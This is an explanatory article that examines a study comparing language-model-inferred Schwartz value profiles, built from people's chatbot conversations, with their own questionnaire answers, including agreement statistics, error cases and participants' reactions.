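# When an AI's account of a person's values differs from the person's own

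## What it means for an AI to represent a person's values

An AI system can infer a person's values from what they write or do. The resulting description or set of scores, called an inferred value profile, often differs from the person's self-report, meaning what they say they value, usually in a questionnaire. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes one such difference. In the study, twenty people talked to a chatbot about their ordinary lives over several weeks. One of them, a historian and writer, sent it 184 messages in 40 days. A language model then used her chats to fill in a values questionnaire as if it were her. For the statement that it is important to her to care for nature, the model answered 2 on a six-point scale, "not like me", whereas she had answered 5, "like me".

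Yun and colleagues assume that no machine-made profile will match its original exactly, and they ask "whether these differences matter to the person being represented". The size of a difference is a poor guide to whether it matters. The historian's three-point gap is large on a six-point scale but might do her no harm, while a one-point gap could determine which emails go out under someone else's name.

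### Values, beliefs and preferences

The questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values differ from attitudes and norms because they hold across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern a specific action or object. For example, wanting the council to keep a particular park open is an attitude, while caring for nature is a value that could affect someone's view on the park, what they eat and how they vote.

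In this theory, a value's importance is relative to the person's other values. Two people may both care about success and kindness and differ only in which they put first when they can't have both. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle to show which ones conflict. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, so one action can serve both. For example, seeking personal success also tends to build authority over others. Values on opposite sides conflict, as a taste for novelty does with respect for old customs. The original theory had ten values, and a later version divides the same circle into 19 narrower ones, including care for nature.

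Yun and colleagues separate a value (what someone deems important) from a belief (what someone views as true) and a preference (what someone picks over something else). The historian might believe that the local river is polluted, prefer a walk to a museum, and value nature, and could hold any one of these without the other two. But Schwartz (2022) himself calls values beliefs, "linked inextricably to affect", or feeling. On his usage, the useful contrast is between values and beliefs about matters of fact, since a person can learn that the river is clean and still care about rivers.

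Values are harder for an AI system to distinguish from preferences, because preferences are most of what a chat contains. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) sets out three levels: values at the top, then goals, which are the concrete ends someone pursues in a given task, then preferences among the available options. The paper notes that a person's value can't always be inferred from their goal. Someone who cycles to work may be doing it for the climate, for their heart or to save the bus fare. Similarly, Schwartz writes that any attitude or behaviour typically has implications for more than one value. Researchers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in keeping with what people consider important, often don't separate values from preferences. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers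 in the field, in which 82% used preferences as a substitute for values and 79% neither defined nor described values.

### The questionnaire and its arithmetic

Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. Each item describes a person in one sentence, and the respondent rates how much that person is like them. The chatbot study used a scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The three nature items describe a woman who finds it important to care for nature, to take part in activities to defend it, and to protect the natural environment from destruction or pollution. Men get the same items with the pronouns changed.

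The questionnaire uses portraits because, as Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, abstract terms such as "equality" work only if people have already put their values into words and can recall them. People can recognise themselves in a portrait without ever having formulated the value. The historian's 5 is therefore a judgement of resemblance, not a direct measurement of the value. The questionnaire's reliability also varies by value. Schwartz gives an average alpha of .72 for the 19 values, with single values running from .48 to .84. Alpha nears 1 when answers to the items for one value rise and fall together. When Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested the PVQ-RR on 53,472 people, it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of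 groups.

Raw answers also reflect how people use rating scales. Some people mark 5 or 6 for nearly everything, and others mostly stay near the middle of the scale. Researchers correct for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's mean over all 57 items from their mean for each value's three items.

centred score = value mean − mean of all 57 answers

Suppose two people both average 4.0 on the nature items. The first averages 4.5 over the whole questionnaire, so her centred score is 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5, and nature matters less to her than most things do. The second averages 3.2 overall, so his centred score is +0.8, and nature matters more to him than most things do. Schwartz wants relative scores because, he argues, attitudes and behaviour depend on trade-offs between values, so a value's place among the others is what predicts them.

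Centring changes what counts as a discrepancy. Suppose the model scored the historian three points low on the nature item, as before, but matched her on the other 56 (the real figures surely differ). Her nature mean would be one point low, since the item is one of three, and her overall mean would be 3/57, or about 0.05, low. After centring, the gap on nature would be about 0.95. If the model had instead scored her exactly one point low on every item, all the raw scores would differ but the centred profiles would be identical. Centred scores also add up to zero across the 19 values, so a profile that places nature too low must place at least one other value too high.

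Yun and colleagues show a real case for universalism-concern, the value that covers equality and justice. One participant scored −0.89 based on their own answers and +0.25 based on the model's. The scores differ by 1.14 points and have opposite signs, so the participant's answers place this value below their own average, while the model's place it above. Centring scores on each person's average does lose information, because someone who cares intensely about everything and someone who cares mildly about everything can have identical profiles. The scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), specifies which kinds of analysis call for centring and which do not.

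### How chat text becomes a score

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. To score a person's values, a researcher gives the model the person's chats and a question, and uses the number it returns. That number doesn't come from counting how often the person mentioned trees, or from any formula that someone could check by hand.

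In the chatbot study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received the conversation history, the text of each of the 57 items and an instruction to answer as if it were the user. For each item, it had to return a reply in the user's voice, a score from 1 to 6, a confidence level and pointers to the chat passages that supported the score. The researchers then put the 57 scores through the same arithmetic as the person's own answers. In the earlier chats, the chatbot had been told to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics, and nobody had steered the conversation toward values.

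Sometimes the chats contain evidence that bears directly on a questionnaire item. One participant had written of wanting "crazy niche out-of-a-movie adventures" and of dreading a boring life. For the portrait of someone who always looks for different things to do, the model gave 6 with 90% confidence, and the participant had also given 6. For other items, the chats may barely touch the subject, but the model must still give a number. It can report low confidence but cannot answer "cannot tell". A person who gives a 2 on the questionnaire is saying that the portrait is not like them. The model can give a 2 on an item about nature because the person was scornful about nature, or because they spent six weeks talking about work instead.

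The model also writes well-written reasons for each score. Yun and colleagues caution that the rhetoric of such an explanation may sway a user whether or not the explanation accurately describes what happened inside the model.

### Three comparisons

Saying that an AI got a person's values right can mean that its profile of her agrees with her questionnaire answers, that she accepts the profile, or that things went as she would have wanted when somebody relied on the profile.

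Measured alignment is the statistical agreement between a profile and a chosen baseline, here the questionnaire. Anyone with both sets of numbers can compute it without involving the person. The same profile gets a different score when the baseline changes. Yun and colleagues used self-report, but they suggest that other studies might use observed behaviour or a questionnaire built for a field such as healthcare.

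Perceived alignment is how far a person judges that the system understands their values or acts on them. Endorsement is narrower and means accepting a particular profile as true of oneself after seeing it. Neither can be inferred from how closely the profile matches the person's own answers. A person can recognise themselves in a profile that scores badly against those answers, or reject one that scores well because a single number offends them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, can also lead people to endorse a profile regardless of its accuracy. Reviewing a profile can also change the answers a person would give, and those answers are the baseline for scoring it. Some participants read the model's reasoning, decided that they had misunderstood a question, and would have answered it differently a second time.

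An invented case from Hegemann and colleagues illustrates the comparison with use. A digital assistant is handling a teacher's email while the teacher is away, and a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The teacher values consistency and has refused such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal that cites the teacher's own rules. The teacher would have granted this request, because in an emergency this severe, care for the student outweighs the rule. This teacher could well have marked consistency as important in a questionnaire and agreed with a profile that said so. The profile would then have passed both earlier comparisons, and the assistant would still have sent the wrong email. Hegemann and colleagues accordingly split perceived value alignment into whether a system seems to understand what matters to its user and whether its actions seem to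 reflect it. Both parts measure the user's impressions, not outcomes such as whether the student got the extension.

### What a profile is for

How much an error weighs depends on what somebody does with the profile. The uses fall into roughly five kinds:

- showing people themselves, as when someone studies a chart of their own values in order to reflect on it
- speaking for them, as when a system drafts a reply in their voice
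- acting for them, as when an assistant turns down a request or books a trip without asking first
- deciding when they cannot, as when doctors and family must work out what an unconscious patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment
- classifying them for others, as when a company sorts its customers by inferred values

The historian's score of 2 for nature has different consequences in each of these cases. If she sees it on a chart, she can say that it is wrong. But she may accept it instead, and come to think of herself as someone who cares little for nature because the chats happened to fall in a busy month. Yun and colleagues worry that a profile can turn a passing state into a permanent trait in this way. If the score shapes a draft email, she can still object, as long as she reads the draft before it is sent. Once the system sends emails she hasn't read, the error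 reaches other people, and she may hear from a friend that she seems indifferent to nature.

When an assistant acts for a person, the order of her values matters more than any single score. Suppose it books her travel and has to weigh the environment against comfort. If comfort ranks higher in both her true profile and the inferred one, she gets the same flight under either, even if a score is off by three points. A much smaller error that swaps the two values could change every booking. Errors on values that never compete in the assistant's decisions are harmless, however large.

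If she is unconscious in hospital, the nature score probably doesn't matter, but a modest error about how much she values making her own decisions could affect every decision about her care. She also can't correct the error. In the other uses, the person described can at least object to a bad profile, provided they get to see it. Here other people have to object for her, and they too know her values only second-hand.

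Classification differs again, because the historian may object to it for being accurate. Participants in the chatbot study often wanted high accuracy when they were reflecting on themselves, but selective disclosure when they imagined employers, friends or family seeing the results. Of the 20 participants, 17 worried about companies using the technology. If an advertiser had a file on the historian, a correct score of 5 for nature might bother her more than the mistaken 2.

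## Measuring the difference: twenty people's chats against their questionnaires

Yun and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how people react to an AI system's account of their values, and they write that benchmarking the model's accuracy was not their goal. But they published agreement figures for all 19 values, which show how closely the chat-based profiles matched the questionnaires. Overall agreement looks fairly good. It looks much worse for several individual values, and for a few of those the questionnaire is partly responsible.

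### The participants and their chats

The researchers recruited participants through their personal and professional networks, and then through the people they had reached that way. The twenty participants were in their twenties, with a mean age of just under 23, and lived in North America, Europe and Asia. Eleven were men and nine were women. Many were students, but the group also included a trade marketer, a cafe cashier and a quantitative engineer. Each received about $84 for at least four hours of chatting and interviews. Yun and colleagues call the group a convenience sample and note that it may contain too few people who put tradition or security first.

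Each participant had to complete at least eight sessions of five minutes or more with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On average they sent 159 messages over 24 days and spent 3.3 hours chatting. A medical student sent 249 messages in nine days, while a doctoral student sent 70 in six weeks. The model produced a full set of 57 scores for each.

Day's basic instructions didn't mention values. But before each session Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's earlier messages and wrote a plan for Day to follow, and one of the two prompts for these plans asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". So some of the chats may have been steered slightly towards what people care about. If so, the model had slightly better evidence than undirected small talk would have provided.

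The participants filled in the PVQ-RR before the interview and were told to answer as they are, not as they would like to be. For the model's version, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the items in batches of five to ten, without access to its answers from the other batches.

### The published figures

The model gave the person's exact answer on 30.1% of items and came within one point on 63.6%. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about .58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

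These averages cover very different results for different values, as a selection from the table by Yun and colleagues makes clear:

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa | Alpha, person's answers | Alpha, model's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | .41 | .76 | .56 |
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | .48 | .64 | .53 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | .01 | .18 | .05 |
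| Tolerance | 31.7% | 76.2% | .19 | .29 | .67 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | .15 | .74 | .70 |
| Societal security | 20.6% | 54.0% | .08 | .71 | .79 |
| Face | 19.0% | 50.8% | .07 | .78 | .78 |
| Power over resources | 22.2% | 49.2% | .11 | .60 | −.12 |

Face means protecting one's public image, and power over resources means wanting wealth and what it brings. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and alpha measures how consistent the answers to the three items for one value are with each other.

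Achievement and humility have the highest kappas. Yun and colleagues suggest that drive and a modest tone are easy to recognise in a young, ambitious group. Face, power over resources and societal security had poor agreement on every measure. In one heading, the paper also lists power over other people among the most misaligned values, but that value did better than power over resources, with 55.6% of answers within one point and a kappa of .23.

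The table also gives the share of answers within two points, which averages about 84% across the 19 values. The other 16% missed by three points or more. For a typical participant that comes to about nine of the 57 items. (Both numbers are calculations from the table, not figures that Yun and colleagues report.)

### How much agreement chance would produce

If the person and the model each answered every item by rolling a die, their answers would be within one point of each other 44% of the time (16 of 36 equally likely pairs) and match exactly 17% of the time (6 of 36). These chance figures are simple arithmetic, not results from the study. The model's 63.6% is better than chance, but by less than the percentage alone suggests. A model that ignored the chats and answered 4 to every item would still come within one point of a person answering at random half the time, whenever that person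 gave a 3, 4 or 5.

The within-one figure is harder to interpret because people don't answer at random. Most people like to think they form their own opinions, so their answers to an item about this will probably cluster near the top of the scale. If the person and the model both chose at random among only 4, 5 and 6, they would land within one point of each other in seven cases out of nine, or 78%. That is higher than the model's figure for all but two of the 19 values. The chance level therefore differs from value to value, so a single benchmark such as 44% is only a rough guide.

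Weighted kappa deals with this by using the answers that people and the model actually gave:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap in the real pairs ÷ average squared gap in shuffled pairs)

Yun and colleagues use the quadratic version of kappa, which squares each gap, so a miss of three points counts nine times as much as a miss of one. The shuffled pairs match the model's answers with people's answers regardless of who they belong to. Kappa is 1 if every pair agrees exactly and 0 if the real pairs are no closer than the shuffled ones. The model that always answers 4 would get 0.

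For self-direction of thought, kappa was .01, although 74.6% of the answers were within one point. The published percentages fit 24 exact matches, 23 misses by one point, 15 by two and one by more. If that last miss was three points, the average squared gap was about 1.46, and a kappa of .01 implies that shuffling would have raised it only to about 1.48 (again calculated from the table). Using somebody else's chats would have barely changed the agreement on this value.

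Humility shows almost the opposite pattern. Its rates of exact matches and of answers within one point are both below the average for all values, and about a quarter of the model's answers missed by three points or more. It still has the highest kappa, because the participants differed widely on humility and the model's answers partly followed those differences.

Yun and colleagues count a value as highly aligned if at least 70% of the answers fall within one point or if kappa reaches .41. Self-direction of thought qualifies by meeting just one of these conditions. If both were required, only achievement would qualify. The average of the 19 kappas, which the paper doesn't give, is about .25.

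Even kappa may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the table seems to pool the three items for each value. The achievement items, for instance, are about having ambitions, being very successful and having others recognise one's achievements. If nearly everybody agrees more with the item about ambitions than with the one about recognition, a model could reproduce that pattern without any information about the person, and kappa would rise.

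### What the rank correlation leaves open

The correlation of .58 has a similar weakness, because people's rankings of their values resemble one another. Most people probably care more about being a good friend than about owning expensive things, so a model can safely predict this of a stranger.

Suppose two people rank five values. The first person's order is friendship, independence, pleasure, tradition, wealth. The second person's is the same except that wealth comes before tradition. If a model gives the first person's list for both, it gets a rank correlation of 1 with the first and .9 with the second, even though it hasn't distinguished between them and has missed the one thing about the second that wasn't typical.

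Yun and colleagues don't say which pairs of scores they used to get .58. They may have compared group averages, pooled everyone's scores, or computed a correlation for each person. A shared order would raise the result in any of these cases.

A researcher could find out how much the common order contributed to the .58 by comparing each participant's chat-based profile with the other nineteen people's questionnaires. An average correlation of .50 for these mismatched pairs would mean that the chats had added little to a general idea of what young people value, while an average of .10 would mean that they had added a lot. The paper doesn't include this comparison. The low kappas suggest, though they don't prove, that a fair part of the .58 comes from the common order.

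This affects how useful the profile is, because an assistant needs weeks of chats to learn where its user would choose differently from most people. It can guess without them that the user prefers comfort to discomfort.

### Where the model's inferences went wrong

One of the clearest errors was on the item about wanting one's country to be secure and stable. The doctoral student who had sent only 70 messages, the fewest of anyone, answered 5. The model answered 2 on his behalf, explaining that this was "not really something I think about". The topic had never come up in his chats, and Yun and colleagues describe the model's answer as inference from silence.

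On the same item, the model and another participant, a history graduate, both gave 5, although he hadn't discussed national security as such either. The model drew on his strategy gaming, his reading about risks from AI and his plans to go to law school. So the model can still infer an answer on a topic missing from the chats if they include something close to it.

Some errors came from the model reading too much into small details. One participant rated being wealthy a 5, but the model gave it a 2 for him. Part of its evidence was that he had eaten a cheap but good kebab for lunch.

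When rating the value of face, the model mistook private shame for a concern about being shamed by others. One participant had written that she exists as if she were embarrassed to exist, and from this the model gave her a 6 for the importance of never being shamed, with 95% confidence. She had given it a 3. She described herself as shy but said she didn't much care what other people thought of her. A second participant also distinguished the shame he inflicts on himself from public humiliation. In both cases, the model used relevant text but put it under the wrong value.

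The error about power over other people is odder, because the setting helped produce the evidence. The model gave a man 5 for wanting the power to make people do what he wants, while he gave himself 2. It relied on his playful attempts to psychoanalyse Day and provoke a reaction. Day's instructions were never to admit to being an AI and to claim to have a body. Plenty of people would tease a chatbot that behaved like this, and their teasing seems to be poor evidence of how they want to treat other people.

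Besides these individual mistakes, Yun and colleagues report that the model tended to overstate values to do with autonomy and understate tradition and power. They think it probably inherited this tendency from its training data. Another cause, at least for tradition, could be that the chats rarely touched on culture. When the researchers sorted the chat topics into six areas of life, only 138 of 2,207 (6.3%) fell under culture, and four of the twenty people had none in that area. If the model treats a lack of discussion as a lack of interest, it will understate values that people rarely chat about, whatever was in its training data.

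A lean that is the same for everybody is easy to fix. If the model scores tradition a point too low for every person, a developer can add the point back, and Yun and colleagues recommend regular calibration against people's own reports. This wouldn't help with the kebab. It also wouldn't help if silence were the cause, because people who had said less would need a larger correction. The paper doesn't give the average gap for each value or the agreement for each person, so readers can't tell how much of the error is a fixed lean, or whether people who wrote more got better profiles.

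### How good the baseline is

All of these figures treat the person's own answers as correct, which is common practice. *Value Portrait* (2025), which develops test items for measuring language models' values, also takes PVQ scores as the ground truth for its human participants, while noting that people may lack insight into their own values. In the chatbot study, however, alpha shows that the questionnaire was a weak baseline for certain values.

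For a value with three items, the formula is:

alpha = 1.5 × (1 − sum of the three items' variances ÷ variance of their total)

If people's answers to the three items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. Alpha can go below 0 if people who score high on one item tend to score low on the others.

In the participants' own answers, alpha for self-direction of thought was .18. The three items concern forming one's views independently, developing one's own opinions and figuring things out oneself. They sound nearly interchangeable, but if their variances are about equal, an alpha of .18 means that their average correlation was only about .07. Alpha was .29 for tolerance and .36 for self-direction of action. All three alphas are below .48, the bottom of the range that Schwartz gives for the questionnaire's values.

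An alpha of .18 can occur even when participants answer carefully, because alpha depends on differences between people. In a group of educated twenty-somethings, nearly everyone may value independent thought highly, and the small differences that remain could be mostly accidental, such as whether somebody felt like a 5 or a 6 that day. The model would then have very little to detect. By the usual formula for unreliable measures, even perfect estimates of each participant's true position would be expected to correlate with this scale at only about .42 (the square root of .18).

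So the kappa of .01 doesn't establish that the model failed on self-direction of thought, since the questionnaire hardly distinguished between the participants either. But participants answered consistently on face, tradition and societal security, with alphas of .78, .74 and .71, and the model still did little better than chance. For these three values, the fault lies more clearly with the model or the chats.

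Alpha for the model's own answers requires more cautious interpretation. The median across the 19 values was .78, against .72 for the participants, and Yun and colleagues conclude that chats can yield assessments about as consistent as a questionnaire's for roughly half the values. But consistent answers can still be wrong. On societal security, the model had an alpha of .79 but a kappa of .08. If it gives a 2 on all three items to people who never mentioned their country and a 5 to those who did, alpha will be high even though the score mostly reflects who happened to talk about politics.

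Power over resources gave the only negative alpha, −.12. Its three items concern the power that money can bring, being wealthy, and owning expensive things that show one's wealth. Yun and colleagues interpret the result as the model separating three ideas that respondents usually treat as one. That is possible, but the model may also have been guessing from very little evidence, and because it answered in separate batches, its guesses on the wealth items needn't have matched.

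The questionnaire would be a more reliable baseline if the comparison used broader groups of values. *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults*, which used the Polish version, pooled the 19 values into four broad groups and found alphas between .81 and .90. These alphas are partly due to the number of items, since longer scales tend to have higher alphas. Pooling also hides differences between values, because it puts care for nature in the same group as loyalty to friends.

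Alpha is also limited to answers from one sitting. Yun and colleagues report no retest, so nobody knows how often these twenty people would have repeated their own answers a few weeks later, and the 30.1% rate of exact matches can't be compared with that ceiling. They also don't report scoring the same chats twice, which would have shown how much the model's scores vary.

Answering habits, as well as misunderstood questions, may have distorted the baseline. One Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose the middle of the scale. Centring doesn't widen a narrow spread of answers, so someone with this habit will seem to disagree with a model whose answers are more spread out, even if both rank her values in the same order.

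### Sixty-three answers from twenty people

Every agreement percentage in the table fits a whole number of answers out of 63, which is what 21 people would give if each answered three items per value. Twenty people would give 60. For achievement, the exact matches come to 46.0%, which is 29 out of 63. With 60 answers, 27 matches would be 45.0% and 28 would be 46.7%.

Yun and colleagues count twenty people everywhere else, including the appendix and the table that lists each participant, and they don't explain the extra answers. One person's data may have been entered twice, or a test run may have stayed in the file. If three answers per value don't belong, removing them would put the within-one figure between about 62% and 67%, so the effect on the overall result is limited. But the unexplained extra respondent is a reason not to put much weight on small differences between values.

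The study's small size is a better reason. Each person contributes three answers per value, but those answers aren't independent, so there are in effect about twenty cases. If we treat kappa roughly as a correlation over twenty people, the 95% interval runs from about .05 to .76 for humility (.48) and from about −.35 to .53 for power over resources (.11). These intervals overlap so much that the values could easily rank in a different order in a second group of twenty. Yun and colleagues ask readers to treat the .58 and the 63.6% as descriptive benchmarks.

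### Other ways of getting values from text

A larger study, Chen and Ye's *From Affect to Values* (2025), took the simpler approach of scoring people's values by counting words. They translated an English dictionary of 1,068 value-related words into Chinese, had native speakers rate how well each translation fitted its value, and kept 1,033 of the resulting 1,938 words before expanding the list. They then compared the counts with 230 people's self-reports and found what they call meaningful correlations. Anybody can recount the words, so the method is much easier to check than a language model's score. But it handles topics a person never mentions no better, because someone who never writes about tradition has a count of zero for it.

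Personality researchers have also worked with more people. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) pairs 555 recorded interviews with the speakers' own answers to a short personality questionnaire. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score people's spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries, and report that the scores converged with self-report. Both papers concern traits such as extraversion. Success with traits is encouraging but doesn't carry over directly to values, because sociability may show in nearly every message, whereas a value like societal security may show only when a particular subject comes up.

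People may also disagree about what a text expresses. In *Whose Values?* (2025), 1,079 people labelled the Schwartz values in 5,211 social media posts, producing 32,370 annotations. Agreement was low, both among the people and between people and language models. People agreed more with predictions from models that took account of the individual reader than they did with other people. They were labelling the values a post expresses, not the values its writer holds, so the results don't measure the same thing as the chatbot study. But they do suggest that part of any discrepancy may come from how the text is read. Two human readers might also have disagreed about whether being "embarrassed to exist" has anything to do with protecting one's public image.

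The most direct way to stop a model from inferring a person's values from what they don't mention is to let it leave ratings blank. In *Value Faces* (2026), a language model rates each of a person's conversations separately on the Schwartz values, and it must enter "No data" for any value that the conversation provides no evidence for or against. It also gives a confidence score for each value and a score for how useful the whole conversation was. With this method, the doctoral student's 2 for his country's security would probably have been a blank. But the resulting profile has gaps, which make it harder to compare with a complete questionnaire. Centring also becomes awkward, because each person's average would cover a different set of values.

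## Which differences those twenty people minded

Yun and colleagues interviewed each of the twenty participants by video after the weeks of chatting, because the agreement figures didn't measure whether anyone minded a particular error. Some people laughed at errors of three points, and others decided that their own questionnaire answers had been wrong. One doctoral student read the model's reasons for disagreeing with him and apparently came to accept them.

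### What the participants saw

The interview lasted 90 minutes or two hours (the paper gives both figures) and began with a graph of everything the person had talked about. A language model had sorted the topics into six areas of life and coloured each one from red to green, depending on how negative or positive the person had sounded. Clicking on a topic showed the chat messages behind it and the model's reasoning. The topics were often very specific, such as cheap chicken recipes or a Taylor Swift obsession. In the survey afterwards, 18 of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate, but several pointed out how much it depended on what they happened to discuss. An engineering student said that if she kept talking about her job, the system would base its whole impression of her on that.

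Next, the participants read answers that four AI personas had written in their name to five questions. Two questions were the same for everyone: what the wealthy owe society, and whether a thriving society depends more on community bonds or on individual freedom. Each participant had written the other three, as questions they would ask to decide whether to befriend somebody, such as "What does love mean to you?" They rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was like them, without knowing what each persona was based on. One persona used the chats, another used only the 19 value scores from the person's questionnaire, and a third used random value scores. The fourth was instructed to be the person's opposite.

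In the final stage, people compared charts of all 19 values, again without labels. Each person chose between their own questionnaire chart and its mirror image, between the AI's chart and its mirror image, and finally between their own chart and the AI's. The researchers made each mirror image by changing the sign of every centred score, so +2 became −2. People learned which chart was which only after choosing. They could then open any of the 57 items and read the model's score, its reply in their voice and its reasons next to their own answer.

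### What the ratings and choices can show

The personas received these average ratings:

| Persona | Wealth question | Community question | Participant's own questions | Overall, rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Based on chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Based on questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

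The percentages are rescaled mean ratings, not shares of people or answers. Yun and colleagues subtracted 1 from each mean rating and divided by 5, so a persona that always got the middle of the scale would score 50%. The random persona's 51% is roughly what a pleasant, general answer would get without any information about the person. The chat-based persona scored much higher, but it beat the questionnaire-based one by only 0.2 points on the six-point scale, while individual ratings had standard deviations of a point or more. On the wealth question, the questionnaire-based persona scored slightly higher.

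The 77% is not comparable with the 63.6% of items on which the model came within one point of the person's answer, because the two figures are different kinds of number and concern different things. Neither of the two successful personas used the inferred value profile. The chat-based persona worked from the conversations and notes about them, and the other worked from the person's own questionnaire. The ratings show that a model can write a recognisable reply from either source, but they do not test the 19 inferred scores.

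The ratings also mix values with style. The researchers combined the two deliberately because people in the pilot tests had naturally judged both at once. The chat-based persona could mention national parks and a fear of heights, which made an answer feel personal to one participant even if it didn't get her values right. A student of Korean literature had listed a question about personality type that nobody else had listed. The persona guessed an introverted type, and in the paper's example the answer received a 6, "very much like me". She is an extrovert, but she thought the guess was fair because Day had only met her in a chatroom.

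People could recognise themselves in two opposing answers. The doctoral student gave a 6 to both the chat-based persona and its opposite, explaining that "they're not contradictory". This may not be a mistake, since someone can sincerely hold both views, but it makes a high rating weak evidence that a persona has picked out what matters most to the person.

In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026), a model inferred the communication styles of twenty people at one organisation from their workplace meetings and chats, then wrote replies based on each person's profile. On the whole, people preferred these replies to generic ones and to ones based on their self-ratings. But these replies also drew on excerpts of the person's real behaviour, which the replies based on self-ratings did not, so people may have liked the familiar details more than the inferred scores.

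The blind choice between charts is a cleaner test of the inferred profile, because the charts had the same format and contained no anecdotes. Fifteen of the twenty people chose the chart from their own questionnaire, and five chose the AI's. If everybody had been guessing, 15 or more would have picked their own only about 2% of the time. So most people did recognise something, though they may partly have been remembering their answers.

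With only twenty people, the share who would choose their own chart in a larger group like this one could be anywhere from about 51% to 91% (a 95% interval calculated from the counts). The paper lists a Singaporean student among the fifteen who chose their own chart, but his choice is doubtful because it also quotes him praising the AI's chart as better than the one from his survey. The paper gives no agreement figures for individuals, so readers can't check whether the five who chose the AI's chart had unusually accurate profiles or filled in their questionnaires unusually carelessly.

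By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 people agreed that AI systems can understand human values, while only 7 thought that AI systems can have them. At least 8 of those 13 had chosen their own chart over the AI's, since only 5 people chose the AI's, so people could agree with the general statement without endorsing the AI's profile of them. The 95% interval around 13 out of 20 runs from about 41% to 85%, so it isn't clear that most similar people would agree that AI systems can understand human values.

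The setting may also have raised the number. The interviewers had built the system they were asking about and had recruited partly among their own contacts, some of whom may have wanted to be kind. The study had no comparison group. Many participants were changing countries or starting degrees or careers, and people at that stage may be easier to persuade about their own values than people who have had longer to discover them.

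### How people took the model's errors

The sharpest objections were often to how strongly the model thought a person held a value. It gave a machine-learning student a 5 for wanting power over others because he had teased Day, while he had given himself a 2. The model's explanation sounded like something he would have typed, and he did enjoy getting a reaction out of the chatbot, but he rejected the inference from curiosity about people to a desire to control them. Another participant said of the model, "it's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give".

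Yun and colleagues report that the strength attributed to each value and the quality of the reasons affected people's judgments more than the order of the values did. The overall correlation of .58 captures neither, because a rank correlation measures only order. A model could put someone's 19 values in exactly the right order and still annoy them by overstating a mild preference.

A bad reason bothered people less when they could see that it was bad. The man whose cheap kebab had counted as evidence that he didn't care about wealth laughed and called the link "super forced". He had rated himself 5 and the model had given him 2, a gap as large as the machine-learning student's, but he dismissed it easily. If he had seen only the low score on a chart, he couldn't have known that it was based partly on the kebab. The cafe cashier had almost the opposite complaint. He had talked to Day about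 meditation and expected the model to infer that he cared for nature, but it gave him a 2 where he had given himself a 6.

The business analyst who had written of being "embarrassed to exist" had a harder case to argue when she rejected the model's rating of 6 for never being shamed. The model's published explanation also cited her people-pleasing, her guilt, and her worry that others would be disappointed in her or find her dramatic. Some of this concerns other people's opinions of her, so the model had more evidence than one remark. But someone can dread letting a friend down without caring about her public image, and the questionnaire puts the shame item under public image. If the analyst is right, the model mistakenly treated several kinds of discomfort as one value.

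The doctoral student had said nothing about his country's security, so the model had no text to misread. It scored his silence as a 2, while his own score was a 5. Shang and colleagues deliberately built a similar rule into their system: if the model finds no evidence of a trait, it assigns a default score that reflects the absence of the behaviour. This makes some sense for talkativeness, since a person who never speaks in meetings probably isn't talkative at work. It makes much less sense for the stability of one's country, which people may not mention because nothing threatens it.

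An inference from what someone didn't say is also hard to argue with. The kebab's owner had something specific to reject, but "not really something I think about" is probably true of most people on most days.

### People who blamed their own answers

For some participants, the difference revealed a fault in the questionnaire or in how they had filled it in. The trade marketer chose the AI's chart before reading any of its reasons. Afterwards she saw that she had misread some items about leadership that the model had understood correctly. "Probably it's my fault," she said. She also asked the researchers what "power over resources" meant, and after they explained it, she said she would have answered as the model did. A quantitative engineer also found that he had misunderstood several questions.

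These are the most convincing cases of the model doing better than the self-report. The trade marketer preferred the AI's chart when she had seen only the chart, so the AI's explanations can't have persuaded her. Anyone can also check her misreading by looking at the item again.

The marketing consultant, who also chose the AI's chart, attributed the difference to what she saw as a general Korean habit of picking something in the middle. She thought she might be more opinionated, "like the AI", if she took the questionnaire again. Her explanation is plausible but harder to check than a misread question. She came up with it while looking at the AI's chart, whose higher peaks may simply have looked more like a personality. Retaking the questionnaire would show whether she gives stronger answers, but she would have the AI's chart in mind.

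Wording also affected the answers. The student of Korean literature hesitated over "secure and stable" because wanting that might make her sound like a Republican, and because she thought society should be energetic rather than stable. Her answer therefore partly reflects how she interpreted those words. The doctoral student's 5 was for the same item, and he may have interpreted them differently.

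### The doctoral student's change of mind

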